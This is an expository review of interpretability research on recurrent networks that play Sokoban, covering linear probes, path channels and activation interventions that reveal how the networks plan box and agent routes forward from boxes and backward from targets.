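# How forward and backward plan representations form during training in Sokoban-playing recurrent networks

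## Sokoban, the recurrent network and the question of order

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target square. Researchers have long used it as a benchmark for planning programs, and since 2019 some have also used it to test whether a neural network can learn to plan when neither its design nor its training procedure specifies how. The main network in that work is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from each moment to the next). After training, its internal state represents paths along which the boxes and the player's piece will later move. These paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network computes.

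Researchers have described this mechanism in the trained network in some detail, but they know much less about how it formed during training. Its parts may have formed together or one after another, and simpler rules for choosing moves may have come first.

### The game and its levels

The player's piece, called the agent in the research literature, moves one square up, down, left or right at a time. When the agent steps onto a square that holds a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box occupies the square beyond the box, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent can't pull boxes.

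These rules make many mistakes permanent. The agent must stand to the left of a box to push it right, so a box in a corner is stuck because walls fill the squares from which a push would free it. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it. If no free target lies along that wall, the level is lost, even if the agent can keep moving. Order matters too, since a box on a target can block the way for the next one. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every level.

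Most of the experiments use Boxoban, a large collection of computer-generated levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose outermost squares are always wall, leaving an 8×8 playing area. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) explain how they made the three sets of levels. The unfiltered set comes straight from a random generator, with 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. For the medium set, they trained a small DRC whose memory they wiped at every game step. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels, and they kept only newly generated levels that it failed in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a full-sized DRC on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then collected 3,332 further medium levels that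 it failed in ten attempts.

A level counts as "medium" if a network with no memory between steps failed it ten times. The medium set is therefore a sensible place to look for planning, though any particular medium level may not need a plan. The unfiltered set, on which the two main networks trained, contains mostly easy levels and some difficult ones.

### What "model-free" means, and the first signs of planning

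In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training changes its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In Sokoban, the rewards are +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

A model-based agent such as DeepMind's MuZero has two further pieces of machinery. One predicts how the game will respond to an action, and the other is a search procedure that uses the predictions to compare possible futures. A model-free agent has neither of these built in. It goes from the current observation, together with whatever it carries in memory, to a choice of move. The DRC's training method is an actor-critic one, in which the network outputs both a probability for each action (the actor) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the critic).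 The core of the weight update is

$$(g_t - v(h_t))\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of observations up to time $t$, $g_t$ is the reward from then on, $v(h_t)$ is the critic's estimate of that reward, and $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the network assigned to the action it took. That action becomes more probable if the reward is higher than the critic's estimate and less probable if it is lower. No term in the expression represents a plan, a path or a future board.

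Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC and were the first to argue that a network trained in this way might be planning. They studied its behaviour rather than its internals, looking for properties that a planner ought to have. The first was success across an enormous range of puzzles. After 20 million training steps, the DRC solved 80% of unfiltered test levels, against 14% for a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without recurrence. After a billion steps, the DRC solved 99% and the ResNet 96%. A value iteration network, whose design imitates a planning algorithm, reached only 56%.

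The DRC also generalized from limited data. When it trained on only 10,000 distinct levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller DRC. On boards with seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%. It also solved about 5% more of the medium levels when Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start, while the network kept computing on the unchanged board. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve with the extra steps.

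The last result has shaped the later work most, because an agent following a fixed table of reactions should not do better when given longer on the same board. The result isn't decisive, though, because complicated learned heuristics could also produce this sort of behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and for that reason they examine the network's internal state directly.

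### Inside DRC(3,3)

DRC(D,N) is a network with D recurrent layers, each of which runs N times per game step. Nearly all of the work concerns DRC(3,3). The details below describe the version that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes.

Until its final stage, the network represents everything in grids with the same shape as the board. A channel is one such grid, with a number for each square. A kernel is a small grid of learned weights through which one channel influences another, or itself. To compute this influence at a given square, the network multiplies the first channel's values at that square and its neighbours by the kernel's weights and adds the results. The same weights apply at every square.

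The encoder first uses two convolutional layers to turn the picture of the board into a stack of 32 channels, $e_t$. Three ConvLSTM layers follow. An LSTM, or long short-term memory, is a standard recurrent unit that uses adjustable gates to control what it keeps, and a ConvLSTM is the same unit with kernels and channels in place of ordinary connections. Each layer maintains a cell state $c$, its internal store, and a hidden state $h$, which the rest of the network receives. Each state has 32 channels, so the three hidden states have 96 in total.

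When layer $d$ runs for the $n$-th time within a game step, it draws on the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer before it, and its own hidden state from the previous run. It combines these four times over, with separate weights each time, to produce four gates called $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$. Each gate starts from a sum of the form

$$W_e * e_t + W_{h_1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{h_2} * h_d^{n-1} + b,$$

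where $*$ means applying 3×3 kernels and $b$ is a constant. The network then squashes $i$ and $o$ into the range from −1 to 1, and $j$ and $f$ into the range from 0 to 1. The update is

$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying square by square and channel by channel. In words: $i$ proposes new content, $j$ decides how much of it to let in, and $f$ decides how much of the old store to keep. The output gate $o$ then sets how strongly the store shows in the hidden state. Because this $o$ can be negative, it can also flip the sign of what it passes on. In the equations of Guez and colleagues the output gate runs only from 0 to 1, so it can dim a signal but never reverse it.

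Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much each of these parts matters by replacing it with its average value at the start of every game step and counting how many levels the network still solved. Performance fell by less than 3% when they replaced the forget gate $f$, and by about 21% when they replaced the stored cell state. When they replaced any one of $i$, $j$, $o$ or the hidden state, the network solved no levels. Most of the information the network carries from one moment to the next therefore seems to travel through the hidden state and the kernels that read it, which is why the analysis of plans concentrates there.

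One pass through all three layers is a tick, and DRC(3,3) performs three ticks per game step with the same weights each time. That gives nine layer computations before each move. The second and third layers each receive input from the layer before them, while the first receives the third layer's hidden state from the previous tick. A 3×3 kernel reaches only the adjacent squares, so a signal that depends on these kernels can cross at most nine squares per game step. Two additions partly overcome this limit. The network takes the mean and the maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a weighted mixture back to every square, and it receives an extra channel that marks the edge of the board.

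After the third tick, the output head flattens the last layer's hidden state into a vector, passes it through a fully connected layer of 256 units, and produces the action probabilities and the critic's estimate. This head contains about 0.8 million of the network's roughly 1.29 million parameters. The encoder and recurrent layers, where the planning appears to happen, have fewer than half a million in total.

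Taufeeque and colleagues call some of the hidden channels "path channels" because high values in them mark squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a given direction. They use the term "plan extension kernels" for the kernels that lengthen these paths.

### Looking at a network in mid-training

A trained network shows only the result of training. To study how its representations form, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at known points during training. They can examine each checkpoint as they would a finished network, by inspecting its weights, reading its internal state or watching how the agent plays.

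The usual tool for reading the network's internal state is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen concept from the activations. The version that Bush and colleagues use most takes the 32 activations for a single square of the board in a single layer, multiplies them by a learned set of weights for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest total. The answers are the four directions plus "never", so the probe has only 160 parameters. It is too simple to work out a route by itself, so if it correctly predicts which way a box will leave a square twenty moves from now, the network has almost certainly worked that out already.

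The main behavioural measurement is the effect of thinking steps, game steps at the start of a level during which the agent is held still. Five thinking steps give DRC(3,3) fifteen extra ticks. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, produced them by feeding the network the opening position repeatedly before letting it act. Six thinking steps raised their fully trained network's solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. The network solved 6.9% of levels only with the thinking steps and 2.2% only without them. In one medium level, the agent without thinking steps first pushed a box one square to the right, which made it impossible to get a second box to a target. With thinking steps, it moved a different box first and solved the level.

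### Two training runs

Nearly all the evidence about order comes from two networks. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained one at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and Taufeeque and colleagues later reverse-engineered it. Bush and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, trained the other. Both are DRC(3,3) networks with 32 channels per layer, trained on the 900,000 unfiltered training levels with IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. The choice of algorithm may matter, since Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) mention in *Pacing Outside the Box* that early trials with PPO, a popular alternative, solved substantially fewer levels. The two training runs otherwise differ considerably.

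| | FAR.AI network | Cambridge network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
| Length of training | 2 billion game steps | 250 million game steps ("transitions") |
| Observation | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 8×8 grid, one of seven symbols per square |
| Cost of each step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Available actions | Four moves | Four moves, or staying put |
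| Experience per training update | 256 games × 20 steps | 16 sequences × 20 steps |
| Success on unseen unfiltered levels | 99.3% | 97.3% |

A training step in the FAR.AI run is not equivalent to one in the Cambridge run, so the two timelines can't be matched by step count alone. Going by the published descriptions, the FAR.AI run used 5,120 steps of experience for each weight update and the Cambridge run used 320, so the Cambridge network could have had sixteen times as many updates at the same step count. This difference matters even though the success rates appear to line up, with the FAR.AI network solving 95.4% of unfiltered test levels after 100 million steps and 97.9% after 500 million, and the Cambridge network reaching a final 97.3% after 250 million.

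The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also fell on different schedules. Both runs started at 0.0004 and reduced it linearly. If the Cambridge schedule spanned the whole run, its rate had fallen by 20% after 50 million steps, while the FAR.AI rate had fallen by about 2.5%.

The two networks were also trained with different step penalties. At 0.1 per step, a ten-step detour cancels the reward for putting a box on a target, while at 0.01 it cancels only a tenth of that reward. A habit of acting before a route is complete could therefore be worthwhile in one run but not in the other. The Cambridge network also didn't need to learn what the colours in a picture mean. So if a structure appears at 20 million steps in one network and an ability appears at 30 million in the other, we can't conclude that the structure came first. Order is meaningful within a single run, or when the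 same sequence appears separately in both runs.

### Three hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that the parts form together. A path channel would be of little use without kernels to extend the path, and the kernels would be of little use without a way to choose between rival paths, so no part would develop far until all of them were forming. If so, the weights behind each part should leave their starting values at about the same checkpoint. At about that time, probes should begin to find long routes and thinking steps should begin to help. No checkpoint should have one part well developed and another missing. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely this can be tested, since two parts that form a few hundred thousand steps apart will look simultaneous if the checkpoints are a million steps apart.

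If the parts instead appear one after another, some checkpoints should contain only part of the mechanism. Channels might mark only the next push or two, with nothing yet to extend them into longer paths, or paths might grow forward from boxes before any grow backward from targets. Competing paths might coexist until the network can suppress the weaker one. To support this view, there has to be a clear gap between the appearance of two parts within a single run, and ideally the gap should recur when training restarts from different random weights. A difference in the size of the weights isn't enough, because a small weight may already do its job and a larger one may not yet do anything useful.

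The third hypothesis is that the network learns local heuristics before it learns to plan. A local heuristic is a rule that picks a move from nearby features of the board without working out a route over several steps, such as "if a box stands between the agent and a target in a straight line, push". Such rules could earn reward very early in training, since a single box on a target is worth a point. If they come first, early checkpoints should solve a fair number of easy levels even though probes find no long routes and thinking steps bring no benefit. Planning could later supplement these rules or replace them. If it supplements them, they should still be at work in the finished network, which should be able to handle simple positions even with its stored paths disabled. If it replaces them, their traces should fade from later checkpoints.

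The heuristics-first hypothesis is compatible with either of the other two, because the planning machinery could still form all at once or in stages after the heuristics. It also makes probe results harder to interpret. A probe learns to predict what the agent will do, and an agent that follows a crude rule can be very predictable over the next move or two. Correctly predicting the next push is therefore weak evidence of planning, much weaker than correctly predicting pushes far ahead on levels where the obvious route fails.

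The order matters because training changes the weights in small steps and favours changes that immediately bring in more reward. Training can therefore build an internal search gradually if each part raises reward as soon as it forms. Parts that raise reward only in combination would need some other explanation, perhaps that they first served separate functions. Taufeeque and colleagues present the finished network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own reasoning, and the order of formation would indicate how easily ordinary reward training produces one.

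## Plans decoded from the trained network's activations

To find plans in an early checkpoint, we first need to know what they look like in the trained network. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the Cambridge network to predict where the agent and the boxes would go. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't need probes for the FAR.AI network, because single channels already mark the paths. Both groups then changed the activations to test whether the agent's moves would change.

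### Two labels for every square

Events on a Sokoban square depend only on the adjacent squares, so Bush and colleagues expected a planning network to make predictions about individual squares. They defined two concepts, each of which labels every square as up, down, left, right or never.

The concept $C_A$, "agent approach direction", labels each square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if the agent will not step onto it again before the level ends. The concept $C_B$, "box push direction", labels each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if the agent will not push a box off it again.

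Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right and then one square up, onto a target. The box's starting square and the square to its right both have the $C_B$ label "right". The square where the box turns has the label "up", and the target has "never", because the box stays there. Once the box leaves its starting square, that square's label becomes "never" as well, unless the agent will later push some box across it.

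These labels depend on what this particular agent does later, so nobody can work them out from the board alone. Bush and colleagues therefore let the agent play each level to the end, then labelled the earlier positions. They trained the probes on 3,000 such episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

The probes take as input the cell state after the last of the three ticks in a game step. A 1×1 probe looks at a single square and gives each label $k$ the score $w_k^\top g$, where $g$ holds the square's 32 activations and $w_k$ the learned weights for that label. A 3×3 probe also takes in the eight neighbouring squares, so it has 1,440 weights instead of 160. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained probes of both sizes on the raw observation, which shows only what currently occupies each square. This baseline measures how well a linear classifier can predict the labels without the network's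 activations.

Most squares have the label "never", so a classifier that always gave that answer would usually be right. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers calculated a separate F1 score for each label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the probe is right when it outputs the label) and recall (how many of the squares with that label it finds). Macro F1 is the plain average of the five scores. These are the results for 1×1 probes on the second layer:

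| Label | $C_A$, network | $C_A$, raw observation | $C_B$, network | $C_B$, raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

The baseline identifies "never" squares well but none of the squares labelled "up", "down" or "left". The $C_B$ probe, which uses the network's activations for the same square, correctly identifies more than 90% of the squares in each push direction. Probes on the other two layers score slightly lower on box pushes, with a macro F1 of about 0.87 each, so the routes are present in every layer, not only the one just before the output.

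The 1×1 baseline is easy to beat because it uses only a single square's contents. The 3×3 baseline is harder to beat because it includes the neighbouring squares, which raise its macro F1 to 0.46 for $C_A$ and 0.52 for $C_B$. The network's scores rise only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.89 for $C_A$ and from 0.93 to 0.95 for $C_B$. Windows of 5×5 and 7×7 squares followed the same pattern. The larger probes should have gained much more if the network spread its prediction for a square over the surrounding positions, so the network seems to represent each prediction at the position of the square it concerns.

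Bush and colleagues also probed for other concepts the network might use. Probes that predicted whether the agent or a box would cross a square at all, regardless of direction, did only slightly better than the directional probes, which suggests that the network does store directions. Reversing the definitions, so that the probes predicted how the agent would leave a square and how a box would arrive on it, gave somewhat worse results. This fits the rules of the game, in which the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

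The most informative alternative was a timed list of moves, giving the action one step from now, two steps from now, and so on up to ten. Linear probes for these concepts beat the raw-observation baseline by only a small margin, even with a whole layer as input and 10,240 weights. The network's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of instructions. Such a map doesn't show which of several planned paths comes first, and $C_B$ can record only one future push per square.

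### Routes that grow as the network computes

When the decoded labels for a whole board are drawn as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Within the first few moves, these paths often make up a complete solution. Most mistakes are in the agent's own path, especially where it walks without pushing a box, and they usually disappear over the following steps. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the box routes and adds the agent's movements where the routes require them.

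Bush and colleagues then decoded the plan repeatedly while it was forming, either at the end of each of the first six game steps or at every tick of the first two steps. The arrows start at a box and lengthen toward a target in some levels, and start at the target in others. In one example, a route grows backward from the lower-right target between the first and fifth ticks until it connects with the lower-right box. In another level, a path extending forward from a box joins a path that has already grown backward from the top-right target. Several routes can lengthen during the same tick because a convolution applies to every square at once. They call this process parallelized bidirectional search.

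The decoded routes can also change when a plan is flawed or the level changes. In one level, an early plan sends a box down a corridor where it would block the agent from another part of the level. Over the next few ticks, the plan switches to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the plan sends two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One box can reach only that target, and over the fourth and fifth ticks the other box's route shifts to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the route changed to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route changed in only some levels.

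The network formed routes between boxes and targets even when the researchers had removed the agent from the board and nothing could move the boxes. In some of those levels, the completed plan later faded, and Bush and colleagues have no explanation for this.

All of this evidence on how routes grow is qualitative. The researchers built the levels by hand to make the routes easy to see, looked only at box routes, and showed five examples of each pattern. They didn't count how often routes grow from boxes, from targets or from both in ordinary levels. The arrows may also be misleading, because the probe outputs only the label with the highest score. If a whole route strengthened gradually but its squares happened to cross the threshold in order, it could look as if it were growing square by square.

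Bush and colleagues showed quantitatively that plans improve with computation. In 1,000 episodes, they held the agent still for five thinking steps and decoded the plan after each of the fifteen ticks. Macro F1 rose over the ticks for both concepts in all three layers. But it would rise in the same way whether routes grew from boxes, from targets or from both ends. Probe scores can therefore show that a checkpoint contains plans, but not how the network built them.

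### Channels that need no probe

A probe adds up 32 activations with learned weights, so its success leaves open which of them carry the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the FAR.AI network's hidden state by eye, watching how each one behaved as the agent played. They could interpret most of them:

| Group | What a strong activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
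| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent's immediate next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The same next move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Entity | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

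The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels make up the 59 path channels. The remaining 37 are non-path channels. "Strong" can mean strongly negative, since some channels mark a path with values below zero. In many channels, the activation for a square appears one or two squares away from it. The researchers corrected for this by trying different shifts and keeping the one that fitted best.

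Taufeeque and colleagues checked their informal channel labels with a regression that predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the future moves of the agent and boxes. Adding the future moves raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations from 21% to 66% for box-movement channels, and from 13% to 51% for agent-movement channels. The correlation for entity channels rose only from 71% to 77%, as expected if they mostly represent the current positions of objects. For unlabelled channels it rose from 16% to 40%, so some information about future moves probably lies outside the channels classed as path channels.

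Taufeeque and colleagues' description also doesn't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save walking. This gap is perhaps unsurprising if the plan is a map of directions without times.

An automatic labelling procedure also found planning channels in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights. The procedure scores each channel by the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the channel's activation separates squares where a move will happen from squares where it won't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and the procedure labels only channels that score above 0.95. It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of the four networks, compared with 38 in the original, and most of them were devoted to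 boxes in every case. These totals include next-action channels. The procedure is only a rough substitute for inspection, since its F1 score against the manual box and agent labels was 73.7%. Still, finding similar channels in all four networks makes it unlikely that path channels are an accident of one run.

### Two pushes over the same square

Some levels require the agent to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across the same square. A single arrow can't represent both pushes. The FAR.AI network handles this with short-term channels, which predict movements well up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels, which do so from about ten steps ahead to the end of the episode. In the manual list, seven of the twenty box-movement channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction.

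The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square through the weights of the winner-takes-all mechanism. This helps the network choose an immediate move, but it would erase the later push if both pushes were stored in the short-term channels. The long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so one of them can store the later push while the earlier one is still pending.

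Taufeeque and colleagues traced what happens at the first push. Before the push, a long-term "down" channel already feeds into a short-term "down" channel at the shared square, but the short-term "right" channel makes a large negative contribution to the $j$ gate there, which controls how much new content enters the store. The short-term "down" channel therefore stays inactive. Once the box has moved right, the "right" activation disappears, the $j$ gate opens, and the "down" push passes into the short-term channel. On average, the activation of the long-term channels falls after the first push for every direction except "up".

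An early checkpoint might therefore have short-term channels but no long-term ones, and the $C_B$ probe might still score fairly well on it. Detecting that stage would require scoring predictions separately by how far ahead they reach, as the AUC analysis of the finished network does.

### Removing and changing the plan

The evidence so far shows that the activations predict what will happen. They could do that without influencing the agent, so both groups also intervened.

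Taufeeque and colleagues first removed the information that selected channels carried from one game step to the next. They set those channels' previous values to zero and let the network recompute the activations from the observation and the other channels. The selected channels could still take part in the current computation but could no longer serve as memory. On medium levels, this reduced the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the 37 non-path channels. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

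The experiment measures how much the agent relies on each group for memory, not how much the group matters overall. The non-path group includes the pooled next-action channels, which the output head uses directly to choose the move, but losing their old values does little harm because the network recalculates them at every step. The network can't easily recalculate a long path in one step, and the larger losses from the path channels indicate that the agent stores it there.

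The researchers then tried to change the agent's next action in 10,000 positions from Boxoban levels by editing a group of channels according to its labels. The edits succeeded 99.7% of the time for the pooled next-action channels, 98.9% for the grid next-action channels, 86.3% for the box-movement channels, and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for box movements and 20.7% for agent movements.

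The agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included many positions where it was. When the plan contains a push, the network copies the box's path into the agent-movement channels, shifted one square to where the agent must stand. The agent-movement channels also extend paths that take the agent to the box. The next-action channels then combine the agent and box channels to extract the move at the agent's current square. Changing the agent's path but not the box's during a push therefore removes only part of the signal, which helps explain the lower score.

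Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes place some of their weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so an edit along a probe's direction also changes irrelevant activations. The difference in performance between editing the channels and editing along the probes' directions is large for agent movements. For boxes, the two methods perform about equally well, and their margins of error (2.1 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probes) overlap.

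Bush and colleagues tested whether they could make the agent follow a different plan from then on, rather than change just one move. They used levels that have a short solution and a longer one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can take either a short or a long path to the boxes and targets. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes start beside targets and the agent can push the fourth along either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting them, for 200 levels per type.

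The intervention adds a probe's own weight vector to the cell state at chosen squares:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent went on to solve the whole level by the longer way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates, with standard deviations over five sets of vectors in brackets:

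| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% (0.5) | 90.1% (1.9) | 98.8% (0.0) |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% (32.7) | 29.8% (36.8) | 27.8% (37.9) |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% (1.4) | 72.7% (1.1) | 80.6% (2.4) |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% (13.9) | 30.9% (25.8) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The third layer gives the clearest result for boxes, with trained vectors succeeding 80.6% of the time, against 4.1% for random vectors. The first layer is less convincing, because the trained vectors beat the random ones by less than two standard deviations of the random results. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, random vectors succeed about 30% of the time on average, but their results vary so much that a few must have worked often. Perhaps a large enough disturbance along the short path sometimes sends the agent the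 other way. The trained vectors work nearly every time, which a general disturbance wouldn't explain. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded plan also switches to the long route after the edit.

When the experiment was repeated without adding "never" along the short route, success fell in both kinds of level, and it fell much further in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The network may therefore rely more on ruling out squares when it plans the agent's path than when it plans a box's route. The same kind of edit, with only a direction added, also let the agent solve levels in which an obvious first push would make the level unsolvable.

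Edits to the agent's path work better than edits to box routes in the Shortcut levels, yet agent-movement channels are the weaker ones in the single-move test. The choice of positions probably explains much of this apparent conflict. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent first has to walk to the boxes without pushing anything, which is when the agent-movement channels control the next move. The experiments also used different networks. Bush and colleagues edited the cell state, while the path channels belong to the hidden state, although Taufeeque and colleagues note that the two states look very similar in the FAR.AI network.

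### Other networks and another game

The representation doesn't depend on having exactly three layers and three ticks. Bush and colleagues trained two other DRC networks for 100 million game steps each. DRC(1,9), which has one layer that runs nine times per game step, solved 84.9% of unseen unfiltered levels, and five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels. Even so, probes recovered both concepts from its cell state far better than from the raw observation, and the Shortcut interventions worked.

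DRC(9,1) has nine layers and runs each once per game step. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% on medium levels from thinking steps. 1×1 probes reliably decoded box routes at layers 6, 7 and 8, and the agent's path only at layers 8 and 9. Box-Shortcut interventions were much more effective at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network revises box routes at layer 6 and derives the agent's moves from them later.

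This order applies to a single pass through the trained network and may not match the order in which the plans formed during training. Gradient descent adjusts all nine layers at once, so the later layers could have learned to produce crude agent paths long before layer 6 produced good box routes, or both could have improved together. The layers show only how the plans depend on each other in the trained network, where the agent's path is easier to compute once it is settled which boxes the agent will push and in which directions.

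Bush and colleagues found similar results in a network without recurrence, a 24-block ResNet that they trained for 250 million game steps and probed after each block. The $C_B$ probes became more accurate up to about the tenth block and the $C_A$ probes up to about the sixteenth, after which both declined. Some of the decoded routes seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, but the evidence for this comes from four example levels, and in two of them the network had no successful plan by the tenth block. Interventions worked very well at the first block, although the probes were less accurate there than later on. If the result holds up, the network can use successive layers to do what a DRC does with successive ticks.

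There is much less evidence outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. They found little when they probed for $C_A$. After some experimentation, they had more success with a shorter horizon, predicting which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded squares often formed a path toward a pill or an edible ghost. They call these results very preliminary and reported no interventions. Sokoban may encourage plans that last until the end of the level, since nothing on its board moves unless the agent moves it.

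### An attempt to rediscover the findings

A test in October 2026 provided some outside evidence on how easy these findings are to reproduce. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six AI research agents, working as a team and running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a trained Sokoban network, the game and the question of whether such a network forms internal plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to the results of Bush and colleagues. The experimenters had divided those results into eleven findings, and an AI grader checked the agents' final reports for each one. On a sample of reports from this and other systems, the grader's verdicts matched those of one of the original paper's authors in 64 of 66 cases.

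Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the eleven findings, or 75.8%. They did best at decoding predictions of future movement and less well at describing how plans form or at changing them. They didn't recover the finding that plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets.

The success modestly supports the probe results, because the agents reached the same results from the trained network without being told what to look for. The support isn't fully independent, though. Chung is an author of both papers, and the original had been public for more than a year, so it could have been in the agents' training data.

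The agents' failure is very weak evidence against bidirectional planning. The grader looked for a report that stated the finding and backed it with evidence, so a miss means that the agents didn't establish it, not that they tested it and found growth in only one direction. Du and Chung observe that the agents were generally good at finding suitable concepts to probe but had trouble using them for deeper explanations. The growth pattern is also the part of the original work that relied most on hand-built levels and visual inspection. A more direct test is to look in the weights for kernels that lengthen a path in each direction, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in the FAR.AI network.

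## How the network's weights extend plans forward and backward

Bush and colleagues saw routes grow from boxes and from targets, but only in a few levels they had built for the purpose. The network's weights offer more general evidence because a kernel applies the same weights at every square of every level. A kernel that lengthens rightward paths can therefore do so wherever such a path appears. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such kernels among the connections between path channels in the FAR.AI network.

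The researchers found that the encoder starts short path segments beside the boxes, the agent and the targets. Recurrent kernels then lengthen these segments, turn them, stop them at obstacles and prune the ones that fail, until a single route remains for each box. The researchers worked this out by inspecting the kernels between the channels they had labelled. They also tried more automated methods, including network pruning, automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, but none worked well.

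One simplification made the weights easier to follow. Because the forget gate and the stored cell state matter much less than the other parts, the researchers treated what the store retains as a constant, $\mu$. The update then becomes

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j).$$

The value of a path channel at a square now depends on only three gates, so the researchers could trace a change in a path to the kernels that raised or lowered those gates.

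### Starting segments at both ends

The encoder's two convolutional layers have no nonlinear step between or after them. Together with the kernel that carries their output to a gate, they collapse into a single kernel that acts directly on the picture of the board. Leaving out constants and effects at the edge of the board,

$$W_{\text{gate}} * \big(W_{E_2} * (W_{E_1} * x)\big) = W_{\text{combined}} * x.$$

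The combined kernels cover 9×9 squares, so they can respond to objects up to about four squares away. They are easy to interpret because the agent, boxes and targets have different colours in the picture and the kernels have separate weights for red, green and blue.

In the box-movement channels, these kernels activate squares in the channel's direction from a box or the agent, and squares in the opposite direction from a target. For example, a "right" channel activates squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, which a box would cross at the start and end of a rightward push. One "right" channel in the first layer starts segments only from the agent and the boxes, so not every channel also starts them from targets.

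These first segments are guesses, because a linear filter can lower its output when a wall is nearby but can't trace a route around the wall or check that a particular box can reach a particular target.

### Forward and backward extension in one kernel

The recurrent kernels lengthen the segments. For a "right" channel, only the middle row of a 3×3 kernel matters for straight extension. If $a(x)$ is the channel's activation at square $x$, counting squares from left to right, the middle row contributes

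$$w_{-1}\,a(x-1) + w_0\,a(x) + w_{+1}\,a(x+1)$$

to the new value at $x$.

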